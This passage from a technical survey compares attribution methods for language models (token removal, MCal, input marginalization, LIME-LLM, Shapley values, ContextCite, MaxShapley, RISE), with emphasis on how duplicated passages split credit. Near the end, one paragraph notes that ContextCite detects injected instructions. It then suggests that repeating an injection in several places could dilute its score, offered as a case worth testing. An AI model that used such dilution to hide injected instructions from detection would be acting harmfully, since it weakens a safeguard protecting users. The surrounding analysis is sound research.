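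Hase and colleagues also disagreed with the usual account of the problem. They argued that the cause of a drop in a given trained model's confidence is clear, because the analyst replaced some tokens and the output changed. Asking what would have happened if the model had been familiar with such inputs is asking about a different model. They objected instead that training never determined the response to a mask, so the response depends on chance factors such as the random starting weights, which people don't expect an explanation to reflect. On this view, the 0.24 in the bridge example is a real property of the model, but hardly anyone reading the score wants to know about it.

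Their remedy was to also train the model on copies of the training texts with most tokens removed and the labels unchanged. This improved accuracy on damaged text by up to 22.9 points, lowered accuracy on normal text by an average of 0.7 points, and nearly erased the differences between removal methods. Someone who can only query a commercial model can't retrain it this way. A developer could, but the scores would describe the retrained model rather than the original one.

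### Correcting the output instead of the text

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave both the model and the damaged text alone and adjust the output. Missingness bias is their term, taken from earlier work on images, for a systematic shift in predictions when parts of the input are missing. They measure it by comparing how often the model chooses each answer on damaged and on original inputs:

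bias = D_KL( answer frequencies on damaged inputs ‖ answer frequencies on original inputs )

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of frequencies are the same. Suppose a model taking a multiple-choice exam picks A, B, C and D equally often on complete questions, but picks A 55% of the time and the others 15% each when half the words are missing. The bias is then about 0.20. When the model's original answer is B, removing almost any word pushes the model towards A, so even irrelevant words appear to support B.

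Their correction, MCal, works on the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. It replaces the list of logits z with

Wz + b

where W is a table of numbers and b a list. With four possible answers this takes only 20 numbers. Sridhar and colleagues choose them so that the corrected output on a damaged input matches the model's original answer on the complete one. The fitting problem is convex, so standard methods find the best possible values. They recommend a separate correction for each proportion of missing input, because the shift usually grows with the damage.

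The experiments covered medical images and tables as well as two sets of medical exam questions, for which they replaced up to 90% of the words with the string "UNKWORDS" and used Llama-3.1-8B. MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining did, although a single correction for all levels of damage typically did worse than retraining. On brain scans, the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest also did better at preserving the model's confidence by themselves. (LIME, from 2016, is the best-known version of the coin-flip surrogate.)

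These results suggest that much of the distortion is a simple bias towards certain answers, which a fixed adjustment can undo. But MCal receives only the logits, so it treats two damaged prompts with the same logits identically, even if one answer changed because the text lost a fact and the other because it lost a verb.

MCal also needs the logits, and many commercial models don't return even log-probabilities. Sridhar and colleagues did apply it to GPT-4o-mini on a few exam questions. In one, the correction gave more weight to "hematuria" (blood in the urine), a hallmark of the drug toxicity being tested, but they note that medical experts would still need to validate such changes. Open-ended answers are harder because every token in the vocabulary counts as a possible answer. With 100,000 tokens, W would have 10 billion entries and would easily overfit. Sridhar and colleagues suggest regularisation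 or keeping only the diagonal of W.

### When the filler restores the missing word

The other approach is to make the text normal again. In input marginalization, Kim and colleagues hide one word, ask BERT how likely each possible replacement is, and average the classifier's output over the replacements:

p(answer without the word) = Σ over words w of q(w) × p(answer with w in the gap)

Here q(w) is the likelihood of w given the rest of the text. They report scores as differences in log-odds, but differences in probability rank the words the same way and are easier to follow. Suppose the numbers for "opened" are as follows.

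| Word in the gap | Likelihood q | Probability of answering "1931" |
|---|---|---|
| opened | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| closed | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| reopened | 0.04 | 0.60 |

The average is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.30 + 0.04 × 0.60 = 0.897, so the score of "opened" is 0.95 − 0.897 = 0.053. Yet the two other words give an average probability of only 0.42. The model relies heavily on "opened", and the score hides this because 90% of the replaced sentences are identical to the original. In general,

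score = (1 − q of the original word) × (original probability − average over the other words)

which here is 0.10 × 0.53. Now compare "traffic". Suppose its likelihood is 0.30 and the alternatives, such as "pedestrians", give an average probability of 0.85. Its score is 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07. So "traffic" ranks above "opened", even though changing "opened" to another word has five times the effect.

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, showed that this happens in practice. In the sentence "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a likelihood of 0.9997 and "air" one of 0.9877, and both words get scores near zero. They then randomised the last layer of the classifier three times, which should change what it responds to, but the scores stayed near zero. Words that BERT can predict easily are common, and across the three datasets it guessed the hidden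 word correctly between 49% and 65% of the time.

A score of zero for "air" correctly measures how much the word adds for a reader who has the rest of the sentence, but it is wrong as a measure of whether the classifier uses the word. Excluding the original word and averaging over the others to fix this would bring back the unnatural text because, as Pham and colleagues point out, nothing else plausible fits between "hot" and "balloons".

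Kim and colleagues reported good results for their method on film reviews. Words that people had labelled neutral got an average score of 0.053, compared with 0.175 when a padding token replaced them. The lower score may partly reflect the same weakness, since a predictable word gets a low score whether or not it matters. Their test of different fillers has a similar problem. After they trained BERT further on film reviews, the score of "film" in one example fell from 0.256 to 0.007. They considered this an improvement, but the extra training also makes BERT better at predicting "film".

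They also replaced the highest-scoring words with BERT's suggestions and found that the classifier's confidence fell faster than it did with the older scores. Pham and colleagues reproduced this result, but when they deleted the words instead of replacing them, simple deletion scores did better. Each test favoured the scoring method that altered text in the same way as the test. When they retrained the classifier without the top-scoring words, deletion was slightly better with 10% of the words removed, and the other differences were not significant.

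Their explanation is that deleting a single word lowered accuracy by only 1 to 5 points on the three datasets, about the same as replacing it. Deleting half the words at random, as LIME does, lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. Using BERT to fill LIME's gaps improved the scores slightly but consistently in the retraining tests, but the scores agreed no better with the words that people had highlighted. Analysts therefore have little reason to replace words instead of deleting them when they remove one at a time, but more reason when they remove many at once.

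### Fluent infilling with a large model

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea with a much stronger filler, Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each altered text, the method chooses which words to keep, and Claude has to copy those exactly and write something new in the gaps. Half of the 20 altered texts use neutral infilling, which aims to preserve the classifier's original label, and the rest use boundary infilling, which aims to change it. If "opened" is removed from the bridge sentence, a boundary infill might be "closed". The instructions for boundary infilling forbid synonyms, which directly guards against restoring the missing word.

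The method was tested on BERT classifiers with 50 texts from each of three datasets. SST-2 contains film reviews, HateXplain contains hateful and offensive posts, and CoLA contains grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The measure was ROC-AUC, the chance that a word people marked as important gets a higher score than a word they didn't mark. Random scores would give a ROC-AUC of 0.5.

| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
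|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| LLiMe (free paraphrase) | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

Mihaila and colleagues report gains over LIME of 34%, 87% and 135%. The two larger percentages are so large mainly because LIME scored far below chance. SHAP also removes words without writing fluent replacements, yet it scored above 0.5 on all three datasets, so broken text can't fully explain LIME's failure. The gain over SHAP on CoLA is about 0.05.

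The results for LLiMe, an earlier method that lets a language model paraphrase freely, support the worry about uncontrolled rewrites. LLiMe also failed to produce valid explanations for 86% of the HateXplain texts, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases. An auditor studying how a model handles abusive language could easily run into the same problem.

A more basic problem with LIME-LLM is that its scores may partly reflect Claude's view of which words carry sentiment. Its boundary strategy has Claude replace words that seem important, such as strong sentiment words, with ones that should change the label. Human annotators probably share Claude's view, so agreement with them can't show whether the scores describe the classifier. The test also included only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, and human judgement is a better guide to these than to its mistakes.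 Mihaila and colleagues have not yet tried the method on generative models or long documents.

### Removing larger units

A simpler way to avoid broken sentences is to remove whole ones. Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020), in *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, took 10,000 Wikipedia excerpts and removed either one random sentence or the same number of random words. They then measured the Wasserstein distance between the BERT embeddings of the original and altered texts, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. The distance was 4.1 when sentences were removed and 8.6 when words were removed. They also trained a classifier to spot altered texts from their embeddings. It performed close to chance when a sentence was missing and much better when five words were missing. With RoBERTa's embeddings, however, the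 classifier could often still detect a missing sentence.

Larger units also need fewer runs. The question-answering texts that Rychener and colleagues used average 138 words but only five sentences. That makes about 10⁴¹ possible subsets of words and about 34 subsets of sentences, so 20 runs can cover more than half of the sentence subsets.

In one comparison, a sentence-based surrogate did better than LIME at finding the sentence that contained the answer to a question. With ten runs each, the sentence method scored about 89 out of 100 and LIME scored 38. LIME reached 58 with 100 runs. The task suits the sentence method, because the target is a sentence and LIME's word scores have to be added up to find it. Still, scoring sentences is probably the better choice for anyone who only wants to know which sentence mattered.

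Removing whole sentences gives less detailed results than removing single words. If removing the bridge sentence lowers the probability of "1931", the score doesn't show whether the model depended on "opened" or would have given any date in the passage. Rychener and colleagues suggest that words may be better units for short texts such as tweets, and paragraphs for long texts whose sentences depend on each other. Complete sentences can also depend on their neighbours, as in the earlier example of the pronoun that changed its reference.

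A compromise is to work with phrases, as *GrammarSHAP* (Mosca, Demitürk and colleagues, 2022) does for classifiers. It uses a parser to divide each sentence into grammatical phrases and computes Shapley values for phrases of several sizes. In the bridge sentence, the parser would probably make "to traffic" one unit and "in 1931" another. Deleting either leaves a normal sentence, but deleting "The Kelder Bridge" does not, so deleting a grammatical unit can still leave ungrammatical text.

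GrammarSHAP replaces phrases with mask tokens instead of deleting them. Mosca and colleagues first tried replacements from other texts, but these sometimes contained the special token that marks the end of a text, which then received a high score. Masks avoided this problem and made the method 60 times faster. An explanation took about three minutes on a laptop, compared with an hour for adding up ordinary word-level scores and two seconds for a coarser method that groups words in pairs. They judged the quality of the explanations only by looking at examples.

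### Do current models tolerate broken text?

Most of these experiments used BERT or similar models, which are small by current standards. Large language models were trained on far more typos, notes and fragments, so they might handle missing words better, but the evidence for this is mixed.

*Beyond Clean Text* (2026) found that large generative models lost less accuracy than BERT-style models when identifying events in Bangla text with spelling and speech-recognition errors. Training on noisy text narrowed the gap considerably, so at least part of the generative models' advantage may come from having seen such errors before.

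Results for missing words are less favourable. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) removed all nouns from several language-understanding tests and measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each model kept. On MNLI, which sets the same task as SNLI but covers many genres of text, RoBERTa kept 72%, the open-weight large models 47–70%, and GPT-4o 56%. On the smaller RTE dataset, the open-weight models kept more than RoBERTa (29–40% against 19%). Size made little difference, as the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3 kept 68% and 70% on MNLI. But removing nouns removes a lot of information, so even a model that reads fragments perfectly should lose accuracy on this test.

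A better test removes words that carry little information. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, asked GPT-4o to delete only function words and punctuation whose removal would not change the meaning. The accuracy of Llama 3 8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 43.0% to 40.3%. Deleting every common function word lowered it to 36.5%. The other three models they tested, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, also lost accuracy. This is fairly direct evidence that output can change when little except grammar is removed, although GPT-4o may have misjudged some deletions.

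Most of the evidence on larger models concerns typos and other noise. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-4o on 100 mathematical word problems. With step-by-step reasoning, its accuracy was 90% on clean text, up from 42% without it, but only 70% on text with typos. *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (2026) found that most types of noise lowered performance on programming tasks for GPT-5, GPT-5-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, which are no longer their developers' newest models. *Brittlebench* (2026) also found commercial frontier models sensitive to altered prompts, but paraphrases written by a language model did comparatively little harm. This supports using fluent rewrites, at least where they can leave everything but the unit under test unchanged.

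None of this shows how large the error in an attribution score will be, because a model can keep the right answer while the probability of that answer changes considerably. An analyst can get a rough idea of the error by damaging text that shouldn't affect the answer. In the bridge example, the analyst could put passage C back into the prompt and delete its verb, leaving "The Kelder Bridge two lanes and a footpath". This removes no information about the opening date. If the probability of "1931" falls about as much as it does when "opened" is missing from passage A, the score for "opened" may mostly reflect broken grammar.

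## How repeated passages divide the credit

Removing a whole passage usually leaves readable text, so damaged sentences are less of a concern here than in the previous section, but repetition still causes problems. If passages A and B both give 1931 as the year the Kelder Bridge opened, removing only one of them leaves the date in the prompt. The credit has to be divided between the two passages, and each scoring rule divides it differently.

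### When any copy is enough

Suppose n passages give the date, any one of them is enough for the answer, and nothing else in the prompt matters. Let v be 1 when at least one of these passages is present and 0 otherwise.

When a passage appears n times in the input, leave-one-out removes one copy and keeps the other n − 1. If n is at least 2, the answer stays the same, so the removed copy gets a score of 0.

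A passage's Shapley value is the average amount it changes v when the passages are added in random order. The first copy added raises v from 0 to 1, and later copies add nothing. Each of the n copies is added before the others in 1/n of the orders, so each scores 1/n.

A linear surrogate fitted to many coin-flip deletions scores each copy as the average v with that copy minus the average v without it. The average with the copy is 1, since v is always 1 when the copy is present. If the copy is missing, v is 0 only when the other n − 1 copies are missing too, which happens with probability 1/2^(n−1), so the average falls by that amount and each copy's score is 1/2^(n−1).

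An analyst can also test each passage alone by comparing a prompt that contains only that passage with a prompt that contains none. The score, v({i}) − v(∅), is 1 no matter how many copies there are.

| Number of copies | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Coin-flip surrogate | Tested alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.0625 | 1 |

The five copies together raise v by 1. Their Shapley values add up to 1, but their leave-one-out scores add up to 0, their surrogate weights to 0.31 and their scores when tested alone to 5.

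Splitting the credit can also change the ranking. Suppose another passage supplies a minor detail of the answer and adds 0.25 to v whenever it is present. All four rules give it 0.25. Under Shapley and the surrogate, each copy of the date ranks above the minor passage when there are two copies, but below it when there are five. With five copies, a reader who looks only at the top of the list would miss the main fact because its credit is split among so many passages.

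The surrogate also fits repeated passages badly. With two copies, its best predictions for zero, one and two copies present are 0.25, 0.75 and 1.25, while the true values are 0, 1 and 1. It explains two thirds of the variance in v. With five copies it explains only 16%, yet its root-mean-square error falls from 0.25 to 0.16. The error falls because nearly every altered prompt still contains a copy, so a prediction close to 1 is nearly always right. A small error on held-out prompts is therefore weak evidence that the surrogate has captured the effect of repeated passages.

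### When the answer needs both passages

In the earlier question about where the bridge's architect was born, one passage names the architect and another gives the architect's birthplace, so v is 1 only when both are present. Removing either passage reduces v to 0, so leave-one-out gives each a score of 1. When the passages are added in random order, the second gets all the credit, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. The surrogate also gives each 1/2, because adding a passage helps only when the other is already there. Each passage scores 0 when tested alone.

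The table compares this with two duplicates, and with two passages that each contribute half of v independently.

| Relation between two passages | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Coin-flip surrogate | Tested alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| either is enough | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| the answer needs both | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| each adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Shapley values are the same in all three rows, so an analyst can't use them to tell whether the passages are duplicates, complements or independent contributions. Credit goes to the first passage added if they are duplicates and to the last if they are complements, and in a random order every passage is equally likely to be first or last. The same is true of larger groups. For example, five passages that are all necessary for the answer score 1/5 each under Shapley and 1/16 each under the surrogate, the same as five duplicates.

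The outer columns do separate the three cases. For two passages, the leave-one-out score minus the score when tested alone is exactly the interaction term from the first section: −1 for the duplicates, 1 for the complements and 0 for the independent pair. (Measures of interaction for larger groups come in the next section.)

### What ContextCite changes

ContextCite is a coin-flip surrogate, but the credit it gives copies differs from the halving rule's figures because Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit it to log-odds and add a LASSO penalty. The credit also depends on the number of runs, which ranged from 32 to 256 in their tests.

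Extra copies look more useful in log-odds than in log-probability, because log-odds stretches the differences between probabilities close to 1. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.01 with no copy of the date, 0.95 with one and 0.99 with two or more. The second copy adds 0.04 to a total gain of 4.60 in log-probability, or about 1%, but 1.65 to a total of 9.19 in log-odds, or 18%. With two copies, the surrogate divides the total equally between them on both scales. With five, each copy gets 9.6% of the total in log-odds and 6.4% in log-probability.

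The effect of the LASSO penalty depends on the scale of v. *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, which uses the same method for tokens, sets the penalty to 0.01. With many runs and inputs coded as 0 and 1, this penalty lowers each positive weight by about 0.04 and sets any smaller ones to zero. If v ran from 0 to 1, the weight of each of five copies would fall from 0.0625 to about 0.02, and with six copies, each copy's weight would be zero. In the log-odds example, each of five copies has a weight of 0.88, so the penalty has little effect.

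LASSO has a reputation for keeping one of several highly correlated variables and dropping the rest more or less arbitrarily. That is less of a risk here because independent coin flips make the copies uncorrelated in the experiment. A bigger risk is that the runs include no informative prompt, meaning one without any of the five copies. A set of 32 runs includes one such prompt on average, but there is a 36% chance that it includes none. That chance falls to 13% with 64 runs and is negligible with 256. Without such a prompt, v would be 1 in every run in the idealised case, and every copy would score exactly 0.

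The argument for sparsity also has a gap. Cohen-Wang and colleagues justify LASSO by showing that few sources are usually relevant to a statement, and they count a source as relevant if removing it changes the statement's probability by a factor of at least two. This is a leave-one-out test, so a statement supported by two sentences that repeat the same fact may count as having no relevant source.

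The main evaluation of ContextCite covered up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of question answering and one of news summaries. It measured how much removing the one, three or five highest-scoring sources lowered the log-probability, and how well the summed scores ranked random deletions by their effect. With only 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and scores based on attention, gradients or text similarity. These averages show that the method often works on ordinary contexts, but they don't isolate the cases with repeated sources.

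One of their examples shows why the scores are hard to interpret. The question asks which artist worked with King Crimson and also released a solo album in 2011, and the response names Steven Wilson and the album *Grace for Drowning*. The four highest scores range from 1.46 to 1.82, and together those sources supply the album, its release date and Wilson's work with King Crimson. Four copies of one sentence could also get similar scores, so the scores alone don't show whether the sources supply different facts or repeat the same one.

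### Tests on retrieved documents

*Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Nematov, Kalai and colleagues, 2025) tests these rules most directly. It studies systems in which a search step adds documents to the prompt, and uses the log-probability of the original answer as v. The tests used 100 general questions from Natural Questions and 100 biomedical questions from BioASQ. Each question came with ten documents: five that could contribute to the answer, four on the same topic that could not, and one that was irrelevant. The models were versions of Qwen, Mistral and Llama with 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters.

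With ten documents there are only 1,024 subsets, so they could compute exact Shapley values. They compared these with leave-one-out, ContextCite and three approximations to Shapley:

- Kernel SHAP fits a linear surrogate too, but weights the subsets so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values.
- TMC-Shapley averages over a sample of random orders and can stop partway through an order.
- Beta Shapley samples the sizes of the subsets from a chosen distribution.

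The four methods that rely on sampling had 32, 64 or 100 runs.

Kernel SHAP came closest to the exact Shapley values, with ContextCite just behind. After 100 runs, both had a Pearson correlation above 0.95 with those values. Kendall's tau, which compares the order of each pair of documents, was above 0.7 on BioASQ and above 0.6 on Natural Questions. A tau of 0.6 means about a fifth of the pairs are in the wrong order. So the approximations were good for the top documents but less reliable for the full ranking.

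In a second, more practical test, Nematov and colleagues searched every group of k documents, for each k from 2 to 5, to find the one whose joint removal lowered v most. They then measured what share of that group appeared among a method's k highest-scoring documents. The table shows their results averaged over the three models, with 100 runs for the sampling methods.

| Method | Natural Questions, k = 2 | Natural Questions, k = 5 | BioASQ, k = 2 | BioASQ, k = 5 |
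|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| ContextCite | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| TMC-Shapley | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Beta Shapley | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Random choice | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The last row, which is not from the paper, shows the baseline for random guessing. Five documents picked at random from ten contain half of the right group on average, so leave-one-out's 0.60 on Natural Questions is only slightly better than guessing, as one would expect if several documents could each supply the answer. Even exact Shapley values missed about a fifth of the most damaging group. They average over all subsets, while this test removes one particular group, so they are not guaranteed to identify it.

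### Duplicates, halves and chains

For their third test, Nematov and colleagues wrote questions about fictional places and people so that the models couldn't answer from memory. The test had 20 cases for each of three relations between two documents. In the redundant cases, both documents gave the same answer. In the cases they call complementary, each document answered half of the question. In the "synergy" cases, the model had to combine the two documents, and the rest of this discussion uses "complementarity" in this sense. Each prompt had ten documents with the two useful ones at the front, and they ran each prompt again with those two swapped.

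In the redundant cases, whichever duplicate came first got the higher score, and swapping the documents reversed the result. Nematov and colleagues call this a position bias, and their printed example suggests that it arises from wording. One document says that the traditional greeting in Blimpton involves "touching elbows while saying" a phrase, and the other describes an "elbow-touch greeting, accompanied by the standard phrase". In each order, Mistral's answer repeats the wording of the document that came first. Since v is the probability of the exact original answer, the first document contributes more because it supplies the words as well as the fact, even though a reader could consider the two documents duplicates.

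The same example shows why leave-one-out scores of real duplicates are often above zero. In the plots by Nematov and colleagues, the highest leave-one-out score was roughly 10 in one order and 30 in the other, compared with Shapley values of roughly 40 and 50. Losing the removed passage's wording can account for much of the leave-one-out score that remains.

All six methods found both documents in the complementary cases. Nematov and colleagues conclude that utility values alone can't distinguish these cases from duplicates, since in both, one document scores high and the other slightly lower. This is true of a single list of Shapley values, but it is too strong as a claim about v, because comparing Shapley values with leave-one-out scores provides some evidence about how the documents are related. In the complementary example, the highest leave-one-out scores were roughly 40 and 60 in the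 two orders, close to the Shapley values of about 60. Among the duplicates, the highest leave-one-out scores were clearly lower than the Shapley values. These are single examples, however.

The synergy cases, where the answer needs both documents, departed most from the ideal scores. The two documents should score equally, but on all three models the one with the direct answer scored much higher on average. Swapping their order made no difference. Nematov and colleagues conclude that the methods undervalue the other document.

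Their example again suggests that the scores may reflect v accurately. The question is how much the most popular actor on the planet Aethelon earns. One document names this actor as Lyra Vael, and the other lists Lyra Vael among the highest earners, with a salary of about 50 million credits. A model given only the second document could easily guess the answer. The computation of v adds to the imbalance because each word of the answer is scored with the earlier words in place. Once the name "Lyra Vael" has appeared, the model needs only the second document to predict the salary, so the first document gets credit for the name but not for identifying whose salary to look up.

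*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* omits the Kernel SHAP step that averages over replacement values, because that step assumes independent features and retrieved documents often share content. Deleting documents instead avoids this assumption, but duplicate documents still split the credit between them.

### How often the choice matters

Repeated passages don't always make a visible difference. In *Shapley Context Pruning*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) shorten prompts by keeping only the most useful sentences. They trained a small network of about 3 million parameters to estimate how useful a set of sentences is for a question. This network supplies v, so their scores describe the network and not the language model that later reads the shortened prompt.

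With the network held fixed, Shapley values and leave-one-out scores performed almost identically on ordinary benchmarks. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several sentences, the chance of ranking a supporting sentence above a distracting one was 78.4% for Shapley and 77.9% for leave-one-out. On MS MARCO, a collection of web search questions, both were 77.3%. In a harder test, five relevant sentences were hidden in a long text, and only 10%, 20% or 30% of the text was kept. Leave-one-out retained all five sentences in 68.5% of cases on average. Shapley values estimated from 50 random orders did so in 65.5%, and needed about 500 orders to match leave-one-out.

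They then built an example that repeats information on purpose. The question asks for the current standard dose of a painkiller and who issued it. Two sentences give the new dose of 8 mg, two name the medical officer responsible, and one says that an older 5 mg rule no longer applies.

| Sentences | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| two giving the 8 mg dose | 0, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.8 |
| two naming the officer | 0, −0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
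| one cancelling the 5 mg rule | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| one stating the old 5 mg dose | −1 | −0.8 |
| four irrelevant | −0.1 to 0 | −0.1 to 0 |

Leave-one-out can't distinguish the repeated sentences from one about hallway lights. An analyst who used it to shorten the prompt could easily delete both copies of the dose. The example is close to the idealised table, but it is a single constructed case. The training also favoured Shapley, because Chen and colleagues defined its objective in terms of Shapley values.

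The benchmark results suggest that the choice of rule matters little when each useful sentence is unique. The choice mattered much more in the tests by Nematov and colleagues, where five documents could contribute to each answer. Duplicates are probably common in web search, since news sites republish the same agency reports.

### Crediting key points instead of deletions

Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, designed a scoring rule for paying publishers whose pages an AI search engine uses. It never deletes a document. A language model first breaks the answer into key points, then rates how well each source supports each point. The value of a set of sources is

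v(S) = Σ over key points j of weight(j) × the highest support for j among the sources in S

Only the best available source counts towards each key point, and a second source with the same content adds nothing to the total. The Shapley values then divide that total. Suppose one source supports a point at 0.9 and another at 0.6. The two share the first 0.6 equally and the better source gets the remaining 0.3, so their scores are 0.6 and 0.3. Exact duplicates get equal shares, and a copy that supports the point slightly less well gets slightly less.

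Once the ratings exist, the scores can be computed by sorting and adding, without running the model on different subsets. The scores for separate key points can be added up because the Shapley value of a sum of two value functions is the sum of their Shapley values. This additivity rule concerns adding value functions, so it holds however much the documents interact, although Nematov and colleagues describe it as violated when they do.

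Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley on 295 questions with six sources each, which two people had labelled for relevance. On the MuSiQue dataset, the highest-scoring sources overlapped with the relevant ones at a Jaccard index of 0.88 (the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both sets). This took 5.4% of the tokens that exact Shapley values required, and Kernel SHAP needed about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for similar quality. The exact values were based on a language model's grades for whole answers, and these grades were erratic. In one case, it gave two answers with the same meaning average grades of 0.3 and 1.0.

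This is good evidence that MaxShapley finds relevant sources with little compute. It provides little evidence about how well the method divides credit between duplicates, because the human labels mark both copies as relevant but don't show how much credit each deserves.

Unlike ContextCite, MaxShapley measures whether a source supports the answer, so a source gets credit even if the model ignored it and answered from memory. Because only the best single source counts for each key point, two sources that support a point only in combination may both get low ratings. The results on multi-step questions suggest that splitting answers into key points often avoids this, but the problem would remain if the answer gave only the final conclusion.

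### Paying, debugging and finding the cause

Whether it is wrong to give each of five copies a fifth of the credit depends on the purpose of the score.

Some form of splitting is hard to avoid when scores determine payment. Patel and colleagues suggest dividing a fixed budget, for example from subscriptions or advertising, in proportion to the scores. If two publishers report the same fact, neither would be paid for it under leave-one-out. Testing each source alone would mean paying for the fact more than once, while Shapley values would split a single payment between the publishers.

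An equal split per document is easy to exploit. If two publishers each have one page with the date, each gets half the credit. If one of them posts three more copies and the search engine retrieves them all, that publisher gets four fifths. Treating each publisher as one unit would restore the equal split, but it still wouldn't reward original reporting over copying, because v contains no information about who wrote the fact first.

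A payment rule could also reward sources for confirming each other. In Patel and colleagues' version, a point with t equally good sources is worth 1 + λ(t − 1), where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5 and five sources, the point is worth 3 and each source gets 0.6. With λ = 0 the rule gives the ordinary split, and with λ = 1 each source gets the full credit it would get alone. Patel and colleagues warn that copies of one report are not independent confirmation, so a system would have to group or remove duplicates first.

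Splitting credit among repeated passages can hide errors during debugging. Suppose five documents wrongly give the date as 1913 and the model repeats the error. An engineer wants to find all five, but a score of 0.2 each could put them below a cutoff. Testing each document alone would flag all five, and leave-one-out scores of 0 would show that fixing only one won't help. For ten documents, the two tests together need 22 runs, compared with 1,024 for exact Shapley values.

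The same concern applies to security. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used ContextCite to look for prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in a document. It ranked the injected text first in 85% to 99% of successful attacks, depending on the model and type of attack. Based on the coin-flip formula, repeating the instruction in five places might considerably lower each copy's score, so such an attack would be worth testing.

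Finding the cause is harder, because the usual test is whether the effect would have happened without it. By that test neither A nor B caused the answer "1931", although together they did. The same problem arises in law when two fires, each big enough to destroy a house, reach it at the same time. Courts have often treated each fire as a cause, which is closer to the score of 1 that each passage gets when tested alone. A Shapley value of 1/2 follows a different convention. Like any score calculated from v, it can't show which passage the model used.

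## Scoring unique contributions, groups and interactions

When a fact appears twice, leave-one-out gives neither copy any credit, and Shapley values give each copy half. Researchers have also proposed scores designed to handle repetition. Some credit a passage only for information that no other passage supplies, some score similar passages together, and some measure how passages combine.

### Credit for unique information

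Sengupta and colleagues propose a score called RISE, short for Redundancy-Insensitive Scoring of Explanation. It uses mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a unit C_i, the other units C_rest and the model's output T,

Δ(i) = I( C_i ; T | C_rest )

RISE(i) = Δ(i) / ( Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(m) )

The vertical bar means the other units are already known, so a unit gets credit only for what it adds to them. The division makes the m scores add up to 1.

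Sengupta and colleagues motivate the score with an example in which a visitor asks three people the way to a café. A says to go straight and turn left, B repeats this, and C says to take the second right. The visitor turns left. The researchers argue that a good explanation should credit A and give B almost nothing, because B adds nothing to A's advice. But the formula treats A and B alike, since A also adds nothing to B's advice. By the researchers' own corollary, exact duplicates each score zero. Crediting A would require an extra rule, such as preferring whichever copy comes first.

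They also state that adding redundant text leaves the scores of the original units unchanged. This conflicts with the corollary when the added text is a copy of one of those units. If the new text tells us nothing about the output beyond what the full original prompt does, the chain rule for mutual information gives

new Δ(i) = old Δ(i) − I( new text ; T | C_rest )

The score falls by the amount of information the new text would provide if unit i were missing. Suppose a passage with the date has 2 bits of unique information and a passage about the lanes has 1 bit, so their RISE scores are 0.67 and 0.33. If someone adds a second copy of the date, both copies score 0 and the lanes passage scores 1. The stated invariance holds only when the added text couldn't replace any of the original units.

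Another difficulty is that mutual information, like correlation, is defined over a population of prompts. The paper's appendix therefore averages over a distribution of prompts, and the scores depend on which distribution the analyst chooses. An instruction that appears word for word in every prompt would score zero, however strongly it affects the output. Two passages that repeat each other in one prompt are duplicates in the sense of the corollary only if they do so throughout the population.

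Conditional information is more natural when there is an actual population of cases. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* compares thirteen retrievers, the search methods that pick passages for a prompt, over many questions. A retriever's unique contribution is the information its rankings add about which passages are useful, once the rankings of all the others are known. The graph-based retrievers were redundant with each other, while BM25, an older method based on keyword matching, still added information. The paper also defines Shapley values for the retrievers, which help readers avoid mistaking a retriever with a low unique contribution for a useless one. Neither measure shows which retriever mattered for a particular answer.

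### The evidence for RISE

Sengupta and colleagues ran their main experiments with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. They duplicated, paraphrased or reordered parts of the prompt and compared scores only where the model's output stayed the same. The table shows the main results. Rank stability is the correlation between the rankings before and after the change, and Dup-Split measures the extent to which credit is spread across copies.

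| Method | Rank stability (higher is better) | Dup-Split (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| RISE | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Perturbation | 0.81 | 0.73 |

RISE spreads credit across copies less than perturbation does, but more than attention does. Still, the paper describes RISE as better than both at suppressing redundancy.

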